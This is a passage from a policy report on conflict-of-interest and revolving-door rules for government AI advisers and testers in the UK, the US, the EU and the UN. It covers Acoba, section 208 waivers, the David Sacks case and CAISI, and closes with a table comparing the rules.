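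These limits are sensible but narrow. They stop Sunak from telephoning a minister on Anthropic's behalf, but he can still explain to the company's lobbyists how ministers think, as long as he reveals nothing confidential. Giving the money away removes a motive for taking the job but doesn't address the access that worried Acoba. Bans like this normally run for two years from a minister's last day in office. Sunak left office in July 2024, so his ban would have ended in July 2026.

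The rules also apply to ministers for only a limited time after they leave office. George Osborne, a former chancellor, didn't need to seek advice before joining OpenAI to lead its international expansion, because he had left the government in 2016. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister who is still a member of parliament, accepted a two-year lobbying ban when he became a paid adviser to a small AI company. The limits on former ministers don't apply to think tanks. Tony Blair's institute advised the Treasury on using AI, although its largest funder is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the technology company Oracle. A committee of the House of Commons is looking into such links.

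Acoba could only advise, and it could not penalise those who ignored it. The government abolished it in October 2025 and gave its work on ministers to the prime minister's ethics adviser. Former ministers who seriously break the rules are now expected to give back their severance pay. That might deter some of them, but a job at an AI developer could easily pay many times as much.

### The American criminal law

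The United States has the toughest law. Section 208 of its criminal code bars executive-branch officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that affects their own financial interests. These include the interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer and any company with which the official is negotiating a job. The maximum prison sentence is one year, or five if the official broke the law wilfully. The president and vice president are exempt.

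Prosecutors don't have to prove that the interest changed a decision. In 1961 the Supreme Court applied an earlier version of the law to a power plant contract. An unpaid, part-time adviser had helped the government with the contract while working for a bank that could expect to finance the plant. The court let the government out of the contract without finding that he was corrupt, because the law was also directed at "conduct that tempts dishonor". Many of today's AI advisers are in a similar position, since they work for the government part-time and keep their main jobs.

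The rule on job talks has also been enforced. In 2004 Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force official, was sentenced to nine months in prison for discussing a job at Boeing while negotiating a large contract for tanker aircraft with the company.

The main limit on section 208 is that it covers only a "particular matter". The term includes a test of one company's model and a rule for the few companies that build the most advanced models, but not a broad policy that affects the whole economy. An official with shares in a developer could therefore help write a national strategy on AI and jobs, but could not decide whether that developer's model was safe enough for the government to use.

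Senior officials declare their interests on a public form and give the value of each holding as a range. The highest range is "over $50 million", so readers can't tell a stake of $60 million from one of $6 billion. Most other staff whose work could raise conflicts file a confidential form, which doesn't include amounts. Many "special government employees", temporary officials who work for up to 130 days a year, also file the confidential form. Section 208 applies to these employees too, but they have an extra way to obtain a waiver.

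### Waivers, and David Sacks

An official can take part despite a conflict if the person who appointed her grants a written waiver, which requires deciding that her interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect her work. For a special government employee on an advisory committee, the test is whether the need for her services outweighs the potential conflict. This test is close to the National Academies' rule on unavoidable conflicts. The public can ask to see both kinds of waiver, though agencies may withhold some details.

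David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 as a special government employee, and kept his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. The White House gave him two waivers of the first kind, one covering cryptocurrency and the other AI. The cryptocurrency waiver, from March 2025, stated that he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of digital assets, of which at least $85 million was his. Both waivers described his remaining interests as too small to affect his work.

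In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still held, including at least 449 in companies with ties to AI. It pointed out that his filings did not give the value of the remaining stakes or the dates he sold others. His spokeswoman replied that he had followed the rules, that government ethics officials had told him which kinds of AI company to sell, and that the job had cost him money.

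The test is whether Sacks's interest is substantial, and outsiders cannot check the White House's judgment on that without the missing values of his investments. The number of investments is weak evidence, because hundreds of small stakes may be worth less than one large one, and nearly every software company now claims to use AI. Sacks also gave up a great deal to take the job.

The test can also favour the very rich, because officials may compare the holding with the person's total wealth. Suppose an adviser worth $1 billion has $10 million in AI companies. That is 1% of his wealth, but a policy that raised the value of that holding by 10% would earn him $1 million. Joan's options are worth $1 million in total and may be most of what she owns, so she would find it harder to get a waiver. Wealth probably reduces temptation, but nobody has shown that it does so in proportion. It would be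 better to publish both the amount and its share of the person's wealth, so that the public can judge the decision.

Sacks and the White House counsel who signed his waivers both work for the president. An ethics officer who depends on the company has the same problem. The Office of Government Ethics advises on waivers but can't veto them. Letting it veto waivers for the president's own staff would help more than a longer form.

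### America's AI testers and advisory committees

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce, tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Its employees are federal officials, so section 208 covers them in full. If Joan worked there, she couldn't test her old company's models while she held her options. The usual exemption for small holdings applies to publicly traded shares, so even someone with 200 options would need a waiver. Joan might also have to stay out of tests of close rivals, if the results would directly and predictably change the value of her options.

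A new official would normally have to stay out of specific matters involving a company she had recently left for at least her first year, even if she had sold all her shares. If she were a permanent official and had to sell shares, she could defer tax on the gain, which removes one good reason for keeping them. The deferral isn't available to special government employees, and it doesn't help anyone whose company won't let her sell.

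The law restricts officials less after they leave. A former official can never represent a company to the government on a specific case she worked on, and senior officials can't lobby their old agency for a year. Neither rule stops them from taking a job at the company. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI's predecessor, joined Anthropic in 2025, after her institute had tested one of its models. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected the tests. But Christiano has also moved from the government to OpenAI's safety committee, and junior testers can see that their work could lead to similar roles. A rule that made senior testers wait a year or two before joining a company whose models they had tested would address this, although it would also make the government's jobs harder to fill.

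CAISI has an institutional conflict that would not appear on any disclosure form. When the Department of Commerce renamed the centre in June 2025, it told CAISI both to test American models and to guard American companies against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Accountants would call the second task an advocacy threat. If CAISI found a serious danger in an American model, the finding would give foreign regulators a reason to act against the company CAISI was meant to defend. Giving the two tasks to different offices would solve this and cost little.

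A 1972 law requires advisory committees to be fairly balanced in their points of view and normally to meet in public. Members who give their own expert judgement are usually special government employees, who are subject to section 208. Members who speak for an industry are "representatives", who are not subject to it. The distinction makes sense, since nobody expects a company's delegate to be neutral. In 2004, however, Congress's auditors found that some agencies had labelled members as representatives despite wanting their independent advice, so nobody checked those members for conflicts. An agency that wants an AI executive on a safety committee has the same temptation, and every report should show the label next to the member's name.

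The table compares the rules. The entries for Britain's Alignment Project and the UN are based on what is public so far, so their unpublished arrangements may be better.

| Body or group | What people declare | Who decides | What the public can see | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict | UN officials, before nomination | Members' posts and the panel's donors; no individual declarations in July 2026 | None announced |
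| EU scientific panel | Interests, including ties to AI providers | The AI Office | Each expert's declaration | Courts can overturn decisions that relied on a conflicted expert |
| UK AI Security Institute staff | Outside interests that bear on their work | Their department | Very little | Civil service discipline |
| Alignment Project advisory board | The government hasn't said | The government hasn't said | Members' names and the grants | None announced |
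| Former UK ministers | Jobs within two years of leaving office | Acoba until October 2025, then the ethics adviser | The advice they receive | Loss of severance pay for serious breaches |
| CAISI staff | Holdings, debts and outside posts | The Department of Commerce | Senior officials' forms, and waivers on request | Fines or prison |
| Experts on US advisory committees | Much the same, usually in confidence | The agency that appoints them | Waivers on request | Fines or prison |
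| Industry representatives on US committees | Usually only whom they represent | The agency that appoints them | Their affiliation | Removal from the committee |
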